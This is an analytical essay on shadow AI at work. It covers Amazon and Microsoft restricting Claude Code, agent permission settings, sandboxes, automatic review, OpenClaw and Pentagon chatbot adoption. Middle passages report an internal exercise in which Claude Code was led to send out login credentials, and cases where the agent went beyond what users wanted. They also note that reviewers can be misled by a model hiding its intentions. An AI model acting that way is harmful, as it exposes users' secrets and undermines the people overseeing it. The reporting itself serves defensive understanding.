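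Amazon engineers needed formal approval to use Claude Code for live products, according to Business Insider's *Amazon limits on Claude Code frustrate employees*. About 1,500 employees backed the tool's formal adoption in an internal forum thread. According to Slashdot's summary of the same reporting, *Amazon Engineers Want Claude Code* (2026), Amazon replied that it had no explicit ban, only stricter requirements for production code, and that about 70% of its software engineers had used Kiro at least once in January 2026.

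Kiro already ran on Anthropic's Claude models, with Amazon's own software around them, so engineers who asked for Claude Code were mainly asking for different software around the models.

The harness matters a great deal in coding. When an engineer asks for a bug fix, the harness searches the company's code and selects which files to give the model. The model proposes a change. The harness edits the file, runs the tests and returns any error messages to the model, which tries again. If the harness leaves out the file that contains the bug, even an excellent model has to propose a fix without the faulty code.

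Small differences also add up over a long task. Suppose a repair takes ten steps and fails if any step goes wrong. With a harness that gets each step right 98% of the time, about 82% of repairs succeed (0.98¹⁰). At 95% per step, about 60% do. Two tools with the same model can therefore seem very different to someone who uses them all day.

The forum thread doesn't show how large the difference was between Kiro and Claude Code. Amazon may have been slower than Anthropic to offer each new version of Claude, in which case the gap came partly from the model. Some employees had a separate complaint that didn't depend on how well Kiro worked. They sold Claude Code to customers through Bedrock, Amazon's platform for outside AI models, and one wrote that customers would ask why they should trust "a tool that we did not approve for internal use".

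Bansal (2026), in *Amazon is determined to use AI for everything*, reports that Dina, a software developer in New York, said Kiro often produced flawed code that she then had to repair or throw away. She is only one developer, and Claude Code might have made many of the same mistakes with the same models.

Amazon relented in early May 2026, when Jim Haughwout, its vice president for developer tools, announced that engineers could use Claude Code and that Codex would follow a week later. Both would run on Bedrock, so engineers would get the tools they wanted on a platform Amazon runs. Tangermann's *Amazon Pushed Its Employees to Use Its In-House AI Coding Tool* reports that an Amazon spokesperson said teams were still "primarily using" Kiro and put its use at 83% of engineers. The article describes those engineers as "leaning on" it.

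The 83% figure may be weak evidence that engineers prefer Kiro. Amazon's January figure counted anyone who had used the tool at least once that month. If the later figure works the same way, it includes engineers who opened Kiro once and did everything else in another tool. It also covers a period when engineers needed special permission to use the main rival on live products. A much better measure of preference would be the share of their work that engineers do in Kiro some months after they got a free choice.

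### Microsoft gives out Claude Code, then takes it back

In December 2025, Microsoft gave thousands of employees access to Claude Code and encouraged even designers and project managers without programming experience to try it. Developers came to prefer it to Microsoft's own GitHub Copilot CLI, which also takes instructions in a text window. Microsoft then decided to cancel most of the Claude Code licences and move people to Copilot CLI. It expected the division that makes Windows and Office to stop using Claude Code by late June 2026, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft pulls Claude Code licenses*, which draws on reporting by The Verge. The cancellations had reportedly begun by 22 May.

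The Decoder reported that Copilot CLI still lacked significant features that Claude Code had. Here too the model was not the main difference, because Copilot CLI also offers Anthropic's models. Rajesh Jha, who headed the division, told staff that Microsoft could shape Copilot CLI around its own code and security requirements. Unnamed sources said cost was also a factor. Microsoft's financial year ends on 30 June, and fewer licences meant lower costs from the start of the next one.

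Other companies had similar trouble with costs. Uber's technology chief said in April that the company had already spent its entire 2026 budget for AI coding tools (Angelo, 2026, *Microsoft reports are exposing AI's real cost problem*). Uber had encouraged the spending by ranking teams on how much they used the tools.

A safe tool can run into the same problem if staff like it. An employer that budgets for 30% of staff to use the tool, and finds that 90% do, may have to cap use or withdraw it just as people have come to depend on it. By then they know what a good tool can do, and a personal subscription is an obvious way to get those capabilities back. It would be safer to start with fewer teams and enough money for heavy use than to offer the tool to everybody and ration it later.

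### What the two cases show about safer substitutes

Both companies restricted tools for reasons of product strategy, and Microsoft also did so because of cost. Amazon's memo asked engineers to help improve Kiro, and Orosz (2026), in *The Pulse*, gives the same explanation for the restrictions. TechRepublic's *Amazon Engineers Revolt Over AI Tool Restrictions* (2026) instead attributes them mainly to security and compliance. The approval rule for live products is consistent with that explanation, and moving Claude Code onto Bedrock may have eased a real concern about where Amazon's code went. But security does not explain why Amazon wanted engineers to use Kiro in particular when it was selling Claude Code to its customers.

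Neither case tests whether people will accept a worse tool for the sake of safety. They may be more willing to do that than to use a worse tool to help their employer's product catch up with a competitor's. The employees in the shadow security study went to some trouble to protect company data, but they seem less likely to do the same for Kiro.

In other respects, Amazon had an easier task than most employers that offer a safer substitute. Kiro used good models, its developers worked for the same company as its users, and Amazon could adapt it to its own code. A hospital or bank that gives staff a chatbot with an older model has none of these advantages. If Amazon's engineers pressed for another tool even when the models were the same, a hospital with a worse model should expect at least some demand for alternatives.

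Software engineers may not be typical of other workers. Many of them use a coding tool for hours a day and notice small differences, while an accountant who asks a chatbot two questions a week may not care which one it is. The engineers at Amazon also complained openly, and we can't infer much from that about how many used unapproved tools in secret. A company with an internal forum and managers who eventually listen may get more complaints and less shadow AI than one where nobody dares to ask.

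Microsoft's withdrawal could provide better evidence about displacement, because it took a popular tool away from people who already had it. The company could count the work laptops in that division that connected to personal Claude accounts before and after June, and compare the change with that in a division whose access stayed the same. A sharp rise only where the licences ended would suggest that the managed accounts had been keeping people from using personal ones.

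### Copilot against ChatGPT

For most office workers, the relevant comparison is between Microsoft 365 Copilot and ChatGPT, which many people know from home. Copilot has long run largely on OpenAI's models, so this comparison is also mainly between harnesses. Copilot can work inside a company's email, documents and meetings, while a personal ChatGPT account normally has access only to what the user gives it.

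Much of the research covers one product at a time. In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) analysed ChatGPT Enterprise using OpenAI's internal records. The amount of text the product generated for customers grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. It grew nearly fourfold among organisations that had adopted the product by June 2025, so new customers don't explain all of the increase.

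The records are strong evidence that organisations with ChatGPT Enterprise use it more and more, but they leave out personal accounts, so they can't show whether Enterprise replaces them. The measure also counts text rather than people, so longer answers raise it even without new users. All five researchers were OpenAI employees or paid contractors.

*Generative AI in Knowledge Work* (2026) covers a Copilot trial that began in May 2024 at a German research organisation. The organisation gave licences to 550 of its about 32,000 employees and asked them repeatedly how useful they found Copilot. The trial aimed to compare administrative staff with scientists, not Copilot with its rivals. The researchers expected about 20% of the licence holders, or 110 people, to respond, but they would have needed about 380 responses to draw firm conclusions about the whole organisation.

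LayerX's monitoring covers both products, and personal logins were far more common with ChatGPT than with Copilot. But people who get Copilot through work already have a work login, while many of the ChatGPT users may have had no managed account to choose. The figures therefore show where unmanaged conversations take place, but they are weak evidence of which product people would pick if they had both on equal terms.

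An employer could test this by giving the same staff managed accounts for both Copilot and ChatGPT and letting them choose between the two for three months. It should count the tasks done with each product rather than the number of users, since nearly everyone would open both at least once. Staff might well prefer Copilot for summarising a meeting and ChatGPT for a difficult analysis. The employer could then decide whether difficult analyses involve confidential material often enough to justify paying for both.

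### Performance or reputation

Staff may prefer a consumer tool because it works better or because they have heard that it does. Either way, they put the same documents into personal accounts, but the remedies differ. Giving the approved tool a new model fixes poor performance, but an employee who never opens the tool because colleagues say it is useless won't notice the improvement.

When the work consists of single answers, a blind test can show how much of staff's preference for a consumer tool comes from its answers and how much from its name. The employer gives staff pairs of answers to their own questions, one from each tool, and asks which they prefer. Half the staff see the tools' names and the other half don't. Suppose 60% of those who see the names prefer the consumer tool's answers, but only 52% of those who don't. The tool's lead over an even split then falls from ten points to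 two, so four fifths of it came from the name.

Such a test would miss most of what Amazon's engineers cared about, because the quality of a harness becomes apparent over a long task. To measure that, the employer could randomly assign engineers to a tool for a month, then count how many repairs passed their tests and how long they took. Comparing the results with the engineers' prior expectations would show how much better or worse each tool performed than its reputation suggested.

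Without tests like these, the cases allow only rough judgements. Argo's gap was real for anyone who paid for ChatGPT. For staff on the free version in early 2024, the differences were the interface, saved conversations and the VPN. The evidence on Kiro is more mixed. Anonymous commenters on Slashdot's summary disagreed, with one seeing little difference between Claude Code and other coding tools and another crediting its plugins and customisation options. The harness probably made some difference, because engineers who use such a tool every day would eventually notice if it were no better, but Claude Code's fame must also have attracted some of the 1,500 supporters.

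Software vendors that survey AI use tend to assume that the gap is real. TechFinitive's *Shadow AI is often a sign* discusses an Aptean survey of 1,535 business decision-makers, 40% of whom used AI tools at work without formal approval. The article suggests that the official tools were not meeting their needs. Of all respondents, 77% said that general-purpose AI can't handle the complexity of large operations, and 88% said that industry-specific AI, which Aptean sells, is critical. But the unapproved tools in other surveys are mostly general-purpose chatbots, so people who leave an approved tool for one are probably not looking for industry-specific software.

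TechFinitive's advice is still sensible. It recommends finding out what task the employee was using the unapproved tool for, then deciding whether a better tool could do it under proper controls. Trying the task in both the approved and unapproved tools may reveal a specific fault to fix, such as a short context limit or a missing upload button.

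## AI agents and the choice of looser settings

An engineer who uses only the approved coding agent, on a managed account, can still give it enough freedom to delete a folder or publish a file before anyone has read the command. Agents such as Claude Code therefore let users choose how tightly to restrict them. The agent can ask the user before each risky action, or work in a sandbox, an isolated space with limited access to files and the network. The loosest setting lets it do almost anything the user could do. Switching to it takes seconds and doesn't require a second account, so an employer that only checks whether people use approved tools won't notice.

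In the choice model, the safe setting now requires effort from users at every command, and they have little reason to expect a penalty for switching to a looser setting that the approved tool offers.

### Approval fatigue

At launch, Claude Code could read files freely but needed approval to change them, run commands or use the network. Anthropic thought this would work because most users were developers, who can tell a harmless command from a destructive one. But users began to tire of the requests within weeks and approved about 93% of them, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026). That August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97%.

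Suppose a developer gets 100 requests a day. Reading one properly takes 20 seconds and clicking "approve" takes two, so careful reading adds 30 minutes a day. If one request in 5,000 is dangerous, the developer has to do 25 extra hours of reading over 50 working days to catch one, and few people would keep that up.

An attentive user would approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people approve by reflex. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, which suggests they read some requests. But people may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the two rates aren't really comparable.

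An experiment that Anthropic commissioned gives better evidence. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one ordinary request with an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 of them (13.6%) rejected it. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Fatigue explains only part of the failure, since even fresh testers missed about five out of six. They worked in a test environment with no files of their own to lose, so they were probably less careful than they would be at work. Anthropic, which was about to replace manual approval as the default, also had a reason to welcome the result. The decline during the session is harder to attribute to the test environment, which was just as artificial at the start.

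Many users turn off permission requests. In June 2026, 49.5% of people using Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. Depending on how Anthropic's percentages are read, between half and nearly all of the people with such rules had one broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed altogether.

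OpenAI has seen the same behaviour with Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that frustrated users switch to full access or write overly broad rules, while others approve commands they don't fully understand. A user who started with the cautious setting may therefore end up with no working safeguard.

Experienced users choose looser settings more often than new users do. New users let Claude Code run without approval in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, and Anthropic found that experienced users do so about twice as often. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more, though The Decoder describes that increase as small. Interrupting helps when an agent spends ten minutes on the wrong approach, but it can't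 undo a deletion that finished before the user could react.

### What a sandbox changes

A sandbox limits what the agent can reach, so the user doesn't have to judge each command. It needs to restrict both files and network connections, as Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains. An agent with unrestricted network access could send out any confidential file it can read, and one with unrestricted file access could tamper with the system and escape the network limits.

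Within these limits, the agent can work without asking. Anthropic reports that its sandbox cut permission requests by 84%. The developer in the example would get 16 requests a day instead of 100, and reading them carefully would take about five extra minutes. If the dangerous command is still among the requests, catching it would take four hours of reading instead of 25.

Sandboxes also protect against mistakes that a user wouldn't catch. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into giving Claude Code instructions that included sending out login credentials. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 repetitions. Asking the employee for approval would have given little protection, because the employee had supplied the instructions. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network access would have reliably prevented the leak.

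A sandbox leaves other dangers in place. Anthropic warns in its documentation that Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer, and that the file-editing tools run outside it. Prompts and the files Claude reads still go to Anthropic, so a sandbox doesn't make a personal account suitable for confidential code. The agent can also damage anything inside the sandbox.

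People who aren't programmers can't judge commands even when they read them, so Anthropic chose a fixed boundary for Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work. Commands run in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can reach only the folders the user selects and any outside services the user connects. But this isolation also kept out the security software that companies use to monitor their laptops, and corporate security teams asked why they couldn't see inside. Administrators can retrieve logs afterwards, but Anthropic admits this is not the same as live monitoring. The isolation that contains the agent may therefore make a company hesitate to approve it.

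### Letting another model decide

AI companies have also begun to let a second model answer the approval requests. In Claude Code's auto mode, routine actions go ahead, and the second model checks the rest against what the user asked for. This model doesn't see Claude's own explanations, so they can't influence its decisions. When it blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

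In the tests in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In the later experiment, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that testers had mostly approved. Auto mode looks much safer than a typical user, but Anthropic concedes that it is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

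OpenAI combines automatic review with a sandbox. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions at the company, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 would have needed a person's approval. The reviewing model approved 713 and rejected seven. Codex found a safer alternative in four of the seven cases, which left three interruptions instead of 720. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers misled the reviewer, and that it does not protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

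How much automatic review improves safety depends on who switches to it. Suppose 100 dangerous commands come up, 25 of them in sessions with all checks off and 75 in sessions where users approve by hand. At the rates in Anthropic's experiment, users catch 10 and the other 90 run. If everybody switches to automatic review, 11 run. If only the people who approve by hand switch, 33 run, and 25 of those are in the sessions with no checks.

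Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and small-team plans from 14 August 2026. A new default mainly affects people who never chose a setting. Anthropic did not change pinned settings and planned to ask some other users once whether they wanted to switch, so those who had turned off all checks could easily keep them off. The announcement came a week before the change, so it contains no data on whether the share of sessions with no checks fell afterward.

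A few signs suggest that automatic review draws people away from looser settings. The software company Gusto adopted auto mode because constant requests were pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that about 10% of Gusto's sessions since mid-May included a blocked action, but this doesn't show how many engineers would otherwise have worked without checks. At OpenAI, most Codex desktop use, measured in tokens, ran under automatic review by the end of April, but the company didn't report which settings those users had switched from.

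### OpenClaw

OpenClaw spread in early 2026 because it would do more than cautious products allowed. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, first released this free, open-source agent in November 2025 under another name. It runs on the user's own computer and works with an outside language model such as Claude. A user can connect it to email, a calendar and files, then send it tasks from a phone through an ordinary messaging app. By early March it had 247,000 stars on GitHub, a site where developers share code. Stars are a kind of bookmark, so they show interest rather than use.

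A safer substitute for the AI agent OpenClaw is harder to build than one for a chatbot, because people want OpenClaw for the same access that makes it risky. It can't answer someone's email, for example, without access to their mailbox. One of its maintainers warned that it was far too dangerous for anyone who couldn't use a command line.

Some employers reacted within weeks. In January, Jason Grad told the 20 employees of his start-up to keep the agent off company hardware and work-linked accounts. A Meta executive told his team to keep it off their work laptops or risk losing their jobs, according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenClaw Security Fears Lead Meta, Other AI Firms To Restrict Its Use*. In March, the Chinese government restricted its use at state agencies, state-owned companies and banks, while several local governments were trying to build an industry around it.

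More restricted versions of OpenClaw followed, including NanoClaw, which runs its agents in containers, a form of sandbox. *Why Nvidia's NemoClaw signals the true enterprise agent era* (Chaudhary, 2026) presents Nvidia's version as an answer to companies' need for guardrails. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, compared OpenClaw to a virus in February, but by May the company was testing a product based on it.

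The OpenClaw Foundation, which now looks after the project, announced its own stricter version in September. Lin (2026), in *OpenClaw Enterprise*, writes that most IT departments ban such agents by default, and that the new version should make them safe without weakening them. The stricter version adds sandboxing, automatic review, detailed permissions and records of what agents do. A month earlier, the foundation had made the looser version more convenient by releasing OpenClaw 2.0, which was easier to install but still didn't turn on its sandbox automatically.

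No good evidence shows that any of these versions has displaced the original. In September OpenClaw Enterprise was suitable only for internal pilots, and Red Hat and OpenAI were among the companies running them. An OpenAI engineer quoted in the announcement praises an internal agent that can trace a fault, write the repair and merge it into the company's code. This suggests that a controlled agent can still be very useful, but the project began at OpenAI and the foundation chose the quotation. In November the opinion piece *OpenClaw is creating a new privileged access problem for security teams* (Perry, 2026) still treated OpenClaw as a danger to companies.

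Even rapid adoption of the enterprise version wouldn't necessarily mean it was replacing OpenClaw agents already in use. At a company where the ban had worked, nobody would have an OpenClaw agent to give up, so the new version would only add agents. It could replace existing agents only where staff had ignored the ban, and their employer may not know who they are.

### Agents the employer doesn't know about

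Canale and Soulis tested whether an employer can find unapproved agents on Windows computers. This is difficult because ordinary software often behaves like an agent. An installer, for example, also connects to an outside service and runs commands. They built a free detector that checks how a program behaves, which service it contacts and what is installed on the computer. They tried it on 12 simulated agents, three other AI components and nine harmless workloads, repeating the tests five times on one workstation.

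Two simple rules based on behaviour alone wrongly flagged every harmless program built to act like an agent. The new detector flagged none of these programs and, in most runs, found every simulated agent. It was much less reliable in further tests, and it missed some kinds of agent. The experiment shows that partial detection is possible, but it used simulated agents on one workstation, so it can't show how well the detector would work across a company or how many real agents staff are running.

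Canale and Soulis also argue that agents could make shadow IT grow exponentially, because the unapproved scripts and tools they leave behind can include further agents. Suppose a company has 100 unapproved tools. If every ten tools lead to three new ones a month and the company retires two of every ten, the total grows by 10% a month and passes 300 within a year. If better detection lets the company retire 3.5 of every ten, the total falls to about 54 after a year. Canale and Soulis present their model as an argument rather than a measurement. Most scripts don't create further scripts, so growth may well slow once employees have automated the tasks they care about.

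The Australian infrastructure managers who knew of no covert agents spoke to Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues between December 2025 and April 2026, while OpenClaw was spreading. Covert agents may have been rare, because energy and water companies are cautious and some had switched off the agent features in their approved tools. But the managers may also have missed some, since monitoring can detect documents going to a chatbot more easily than it can detect a program working on a laptop. One interviewee dismissed the idea that anyone was building agents "in the dark", but an employee can install a ready-made one.

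Some interviewees described system administrators who could install whatever they liked and sometimes did so without approval. An agent that an administrator installed could do far more damage than one on an ordinary employee's laptop.

### Less work or more warnings

Several of the Australian organisations preferred to warn staff rather than block tools, partly because they feared that bans would push AI use onto personal devices. Canale and Soulis took a similar approach with their detector, which shows the user a notice when it finds an agent and records that they acknowledged it. The notice can help somebody who didn't know the rule, and the employer learns that the agent exists. But the record proves only that the person clicked, and the experience with approval requests suggests that people will pay less attention to the notices as they see more of them. The detector's evaluation didn't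 cover whether the notice changed behaviour.

Other designs make the safe setting the convenient one. The code editor Zed now runs its agent's command and web-fetching tools in a sandbox by default. Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* explains that this coding tool runs commands automatically in a sandbox without network access, although users can choose to approve every action. Users who stay in the sandbox get fewer interruptions, so they have less reason to look for a looser setting.

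This works only if the sandbox suits the work. Anthropic notes that each new capability needs setting up, and that tasks requiring network access break the isolation. An engineer who needs a blocked service 50 times a day goes back to approving requests by reflex. An employer can reduce reflexive approval by allowing the specific actions that engineers request most often. The settings in OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* automatically include known development folders in the sandbox, send requests to a reviewing model and don't offer full access.

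Engineers may install a different agent if they lose the loosest setting and find the remaining ones too inconvenient, so it is safer to make those convenient before removing it. Warnings then make most sense for rare actions that nobody can undo. Anthropic still recommends that a person review risky changes to live systems before Claude makes them, and someone who sees one such request a week is more likely to read it than someone who sees a hundred a day.

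## Where approved tools did win users over

Within ten months of its launch, 1.7 million people at the US Department of Defense had used GenAI.mil, the department's approved AI platform. Approved tools can evidently compete with consumer ones. The department has published much less about whether these people stopped using public chatbots, or about which of its many measures led them to use GenAI.mil.

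### From NIPRGPT to GenAI.mil

The Air Force's research laboratory launched an in-house chatbot called NIPRGPT in June 2024, named after the military's network for unclassified work. Its leaders wanted a secure tool that would keep troops from putting sensitive data into unauthorised ones, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT*. More than 80,000 members of the Air Force and Space Force tried it within three months. About 700,000 people across the department had used it by the time it closed on 31 December 2025.

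NIPRGPT attracted users despite serious drawbacks. The Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT Cybersecurity FAQ* (2025) explains that staff could not enter personal or health information and that the system logged every interaction. A notice at login warned that the government could inspect stored data and monitor communications, including for misconduct investigations. In April 2025 the Army blocked NIPRGPT from its networks over security and data concerns. Monitoring may have put some people off, but it didn't prevent wide use. The chatbot reportedly ran on versions of Gemini and Claude, so its capability gap may have been smaller than that of Argonne's Argo in 2024.

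The department launched GenAI.mil on 9 December 2025 with Google's Gemini. The Air Force then brought forward NIPRGPT's closure, leaving users three weeks to move. It provided no export tool, and chat histories would become unavailable, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force sunsetting NIPRGPT generative AI platform by Dec. 31*. The Air Force admitted in its memo that GenAI.mil might not meet every need. Saved history usually gives people a reason to stay with a tool, but here the employer removed it. Someone who lost months of work this way has some reason to keep later work in an account they control.

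### Total users or daily users?

GenAI.mil had 1.1 million unique users in early February 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil*. In May, Smith's *Pentagon AI User Base Hits 1.5M as Battlefield Integration Accelerates* (2026) put the platform's users at more than 1.3 million. On 12 June, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that one and a half million people were "using AI every day", as quoted in DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026). The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* reported this as 1.5 million daily users.

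Michael's 1.5 million is almost certainly the number of people who had ever used the platform, rather than the number who used it daily. Later that month the Pentagon's AI office wrote that over 1.6 million people "have used" it. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) reports that in September James Mazol, a senior research official, put the total at 1.7 million and said that about half a million of them seemed to use generative AI "pretty much every day". If 1.5 million had been the daily figure, daily use would have fallen by two thirds over the summer. The half million are about 29% of those who have tried the platform and 17% of the department's three million personnel.

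In *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use*, Rogelberg (2026) divided 1.5 million by a workforce of 3.5 million to calculate that roughly 43% of staff were using AI. That share probably includes people who logged in once and never came back.

*GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026), published the same week as Mazol's remarks, gives a weekly figure higher than Mazol's total for the platform's whole history. The two figures can't both be right if they count people the same way. The larger one might count people twice if they used both Gemini and ChatGPT, but that is a guess.

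The starting figure of 80,000 is even less clear, because officials and journalists have attached it to at least five different things:

| Where the figure appears | What the 80,000 refers to | Date it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Air & Space Forces Magazine | People who had tried NIPRGPT | First three months from June 2024 |
| Mazol, quoted by Harper | Department staff using generative AI | Start of the second Trump administration, January 2025 |
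| Smith | The department's AI users | About May 2025 |
| Rogelberg | Staff using commercial AI tools | December 2025 |
| The Next Web | GenAI.mil users at launch | December 2025 |

The last version is the least believable. The Next Web describes a platform that struggled until the Pentagon added Gemini, but Gemini was there on the first day. The 80,000 figure also can't cover everyone in the department who had tried generative AI by December 2025, since 700,000 had used NIPRGPT alone. It might be an estimate of regular users or of people using commercial products, or it might even be the old NIPRGPT figure, which officials repeated after forgetting its source.

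The growth figure depends on the baseline. The 1,775% in Rogelberg's title is growth from 80,000 to 1.5 million. Comparing NIPRGPT's total of 700,000 with GenAI.mil's 1.7 million gives growth of about 143%. That is still impressive, since NIPRGPT took 18 months to reach its total and GenAI.mil passed it in less than two months.

### Why so many people logged in

Orders from above probably explain much of the early rush. On launch day Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told every member of the department to log in, learn the tool and work it into their routines immediately. DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here* reports that a pop-up with the words "I want YOU to use AI" appeared on government computers, and that some staff in one Army office wondered whether hackers had put it there. The platform gained about 20,000 users a day in its first eight weeks and about 2,600 a day from then until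 late September. Most launches start fast, but an order to log in also inflates the user count, because people can obey it by logging in once.

Some people ignored the order. A senior enlisted leader in the Air Force complained that the department had provided no training and addressed nobody's concerns, and decided not to use the platform until the department gave specific instructions. An order can speed up adoption, but NIPRGPT had attracted 700,000 people without a department-wide order of this kind.

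Milder encouragement also goes with higher adoption. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) reports a survey of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations. About 83% of workers whose employers encouraged them to use AI chatbots had used them for work, compared with 47% of those who weren't encouraged. Some employers may have encouraged chatbots because their staff were already keen to use them. The figures also measure whether workers used chatbots, not whether approved tools replaced unapproved ones, so a worker who responds to encouragement by opening a personal account counts towards the 83%.

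It is less clear that better models won users over. One senior Army official called Gemini one of the best models the military had provided, if not the best. Another defence official said people were "furious" that the platform could do less than NIPRGPT. Since NIPRGPT reportedly included a version of Gemini, the two platforms may have differed more in the software around their models than in the models themselves.

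The platform also grew without the most popular consumer product. ChatGPT accounted for nearly 65% of the general public's visits to chatbot sites, about three times Gemini's share, according to a January study cited in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set*. That article treats ChatGPT and Grok as already added in February, but staff could not use them on GenAI.mil until 31 August, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). Gemini alone therefore attracted the first 1.6 million users. An employer can get high adoption without offering the most popular chatbot, though people may keep it on their phones.

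Staff also had few alternatives at work. Michael said they already knew from their private lives what AI could do, but "it just wasn't available at work". The Air Force had closed NIPRGPT, and the Navy made GenAI.mil its mandated platform. But the Army kept some of its other models, so GenAI.mil was not the only approved option there.

Michael's explanation was that the department simply put the tool in front of people. It appeared on their work computers, they didn't have to buy a subscription, and they could enter controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive material below the level of secret. A public chatbot can't offer that last advantage. In the earlier invented example, the consumer tool saves 30 minutes on a report and the approved one saves 17 after the effort of reaching it. If a careful employee has to spend 15 minutes removing sensitive details before using the consumer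 tool, it saves only 15 minutes. The approved tool then saves two minutes more, even if the employee expects no penalty for using the consumer tool.

The department could separate some of these causes with data it probably already has. If orders and a lack of alternatives matter most, the share of near-daily users should be higher in the Navy than in the Army, after adjusting for differences in their work. If the choice of model matters, near-daily use should have risen after 31 August, especially among people who had tried Gemini and stopped. Mazol's figure of half a million can't show whether it rose, because it dates from three weeks after ChatGPT arrived and there is no comparable earlier figure.

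### What happened to personal use

None of these sources gives the number of service members who used personal AI accounts for work before or after GenAI.mil was introduced. NIPRGPT had only 700,000 users in all, so at least a million of GenAI.mil's 1.7 million users had never used it. Some of that million may have switched from public chatbots, but others may have come from the Army's chatbot or may not have used AI before.

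A few interviews suggest that some people did switch. Several sources told DefenseScoop that personnel had already been using commercial models for emails, performance reviews and other paperwork, which one official feared might have leaked data. An infantry corporal who had only ever used commercial models began using GenAI.mil to write his company's standard procedures, which he might otherwise have done with a public chatbot, and his superiors praised him. But he didn't say he had stopped using public chatbots, and a handful of interviews from the first ten days can't show what 1.7 million people did.

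The number of agents created is no better as a measure of switching. DefenseScoop (2026) reported in April that staff had created 100,000 agents on the platform. Some people therefore did more than log in, but the count doesn't show how many agents anyone used more than once, or whether the agents replaced work done elsewhere.

### What blocking achieves

The strongest case for blocking comes from the same Netskope report that recorded the fall in personal accounts. The number of AI apps Netskope tracks rose from 317 to more than 1,600 in a year, while the number in use at the average organisation rose only from six to eight. If use had grown at the same rate, the average would have been about 30. Netskope concludes that policies blocking unwanted apps have "generally been very effective".

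That benchmark of 30 is far too high. Most new apps attract few users, and somebody who is happy with one chatbot has no need for five more, so a fivefold rise in the number of apps doesn't mean people use five times as many. Netskope's list may also have grown partly because Netskope got better at finding existing apps.

Another Netskope figure gives a better estimate. The average organisation actively blocks ten AI apps, and Netskope counts a block as active only if it has stopped someone from using the app. So staff at the average organisation used eight apps and tried to use about ten more. Without the blocks they might have used as many as 18, though they would surely have dropped some after one visit. Blocking therefore seems to keep a good number of apps off company networks.

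However, the most common blocks wouldn't help much with the usual problem, which is employees using personal accounts. Even if an employer allows only one app, every employee could still use it through a personal account. Organisations most often block ZeroGPT, which claims to detect AI-written text (45%), and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek (43%). ChatGPT is in use at 77% of organisations, but only 28% have real-time controls on personal ChatGPT accounts.

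Netskope also points out that the number of apps rose from 47 to 89 in the 1% of organisations with the most apps, and attributes this to lax controls. That may well be right, but these organisations may also be larger or employ more software developers, who try more tools. A comparison of similar organisations with and without blocks would be more convincing, and it could start with the 10% of Netskope's customers that don't block any apps.

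Other figures in the report suggest that controls don't always reduce the activity they target. The share of organisations with real-time controls on data going to personal cloud apps, such as a private Google Drive, rose from 70% to 77%. Traffic to personal cloud accounts stayed about the same, and the share of staff uploading data to them rose by 21%. The controls may still have worked, since many are designed to stop sensitive files rather than all traffic, and the remaining uploads could have been harmless.

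Netskope's data also don't show what happens after the block page appears. Employees may open the approved tool, do the work without AI or use the blocked app on a phone. All three reduce the number of apps on the network, but only the first two protect the document. An employer could learn more by checking whether blocked employees open the approved tool within the next few minutes. If most do, the block probably redirected them. Otherwise, the employer would have to ask them whether they worked without AI or used a phone.

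### The 89% claim and other before-and-after figures

People who advise on shadow AI often claim that supplying approved tools cuts unauthorised use by 89%. TechRadar attributes the figure to one unnamed healthcare system that replaced a ban with approved tools. In *Shadow AI Is Not a Policy Problem, It Is a Strategy Signal*, del Águila applies it to organisations in general and attributes it to Microsoft research published at a 2026 security conference, but doesn't name the study.

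The 89% figure isn't a sound basis for an employer's decision. A result from one healthcare system can't support a general rule, and at least one of the two accounts seems to have the origin wrong, since both give the same number. Without the original study, readers can't check how many staff it covered, how long it lasted or what it counted as unauthorised.

The definition of unauthorised use matters a great deal when an employer lifts a ban. Suppose 1,000 hospital staff use a chatbot through personal accounts while the hospital forbids all AI. The hospital then approves that chatbot, and 890 of them carry on as before while the other 110 switch to unapproved tools. Unauthorised use has fallen by 89%, but the 890 are still putting the same documents into the same personal accounts. The fall would also have been 89% if they had moved to managed accounts, and that would have been a real improvement.

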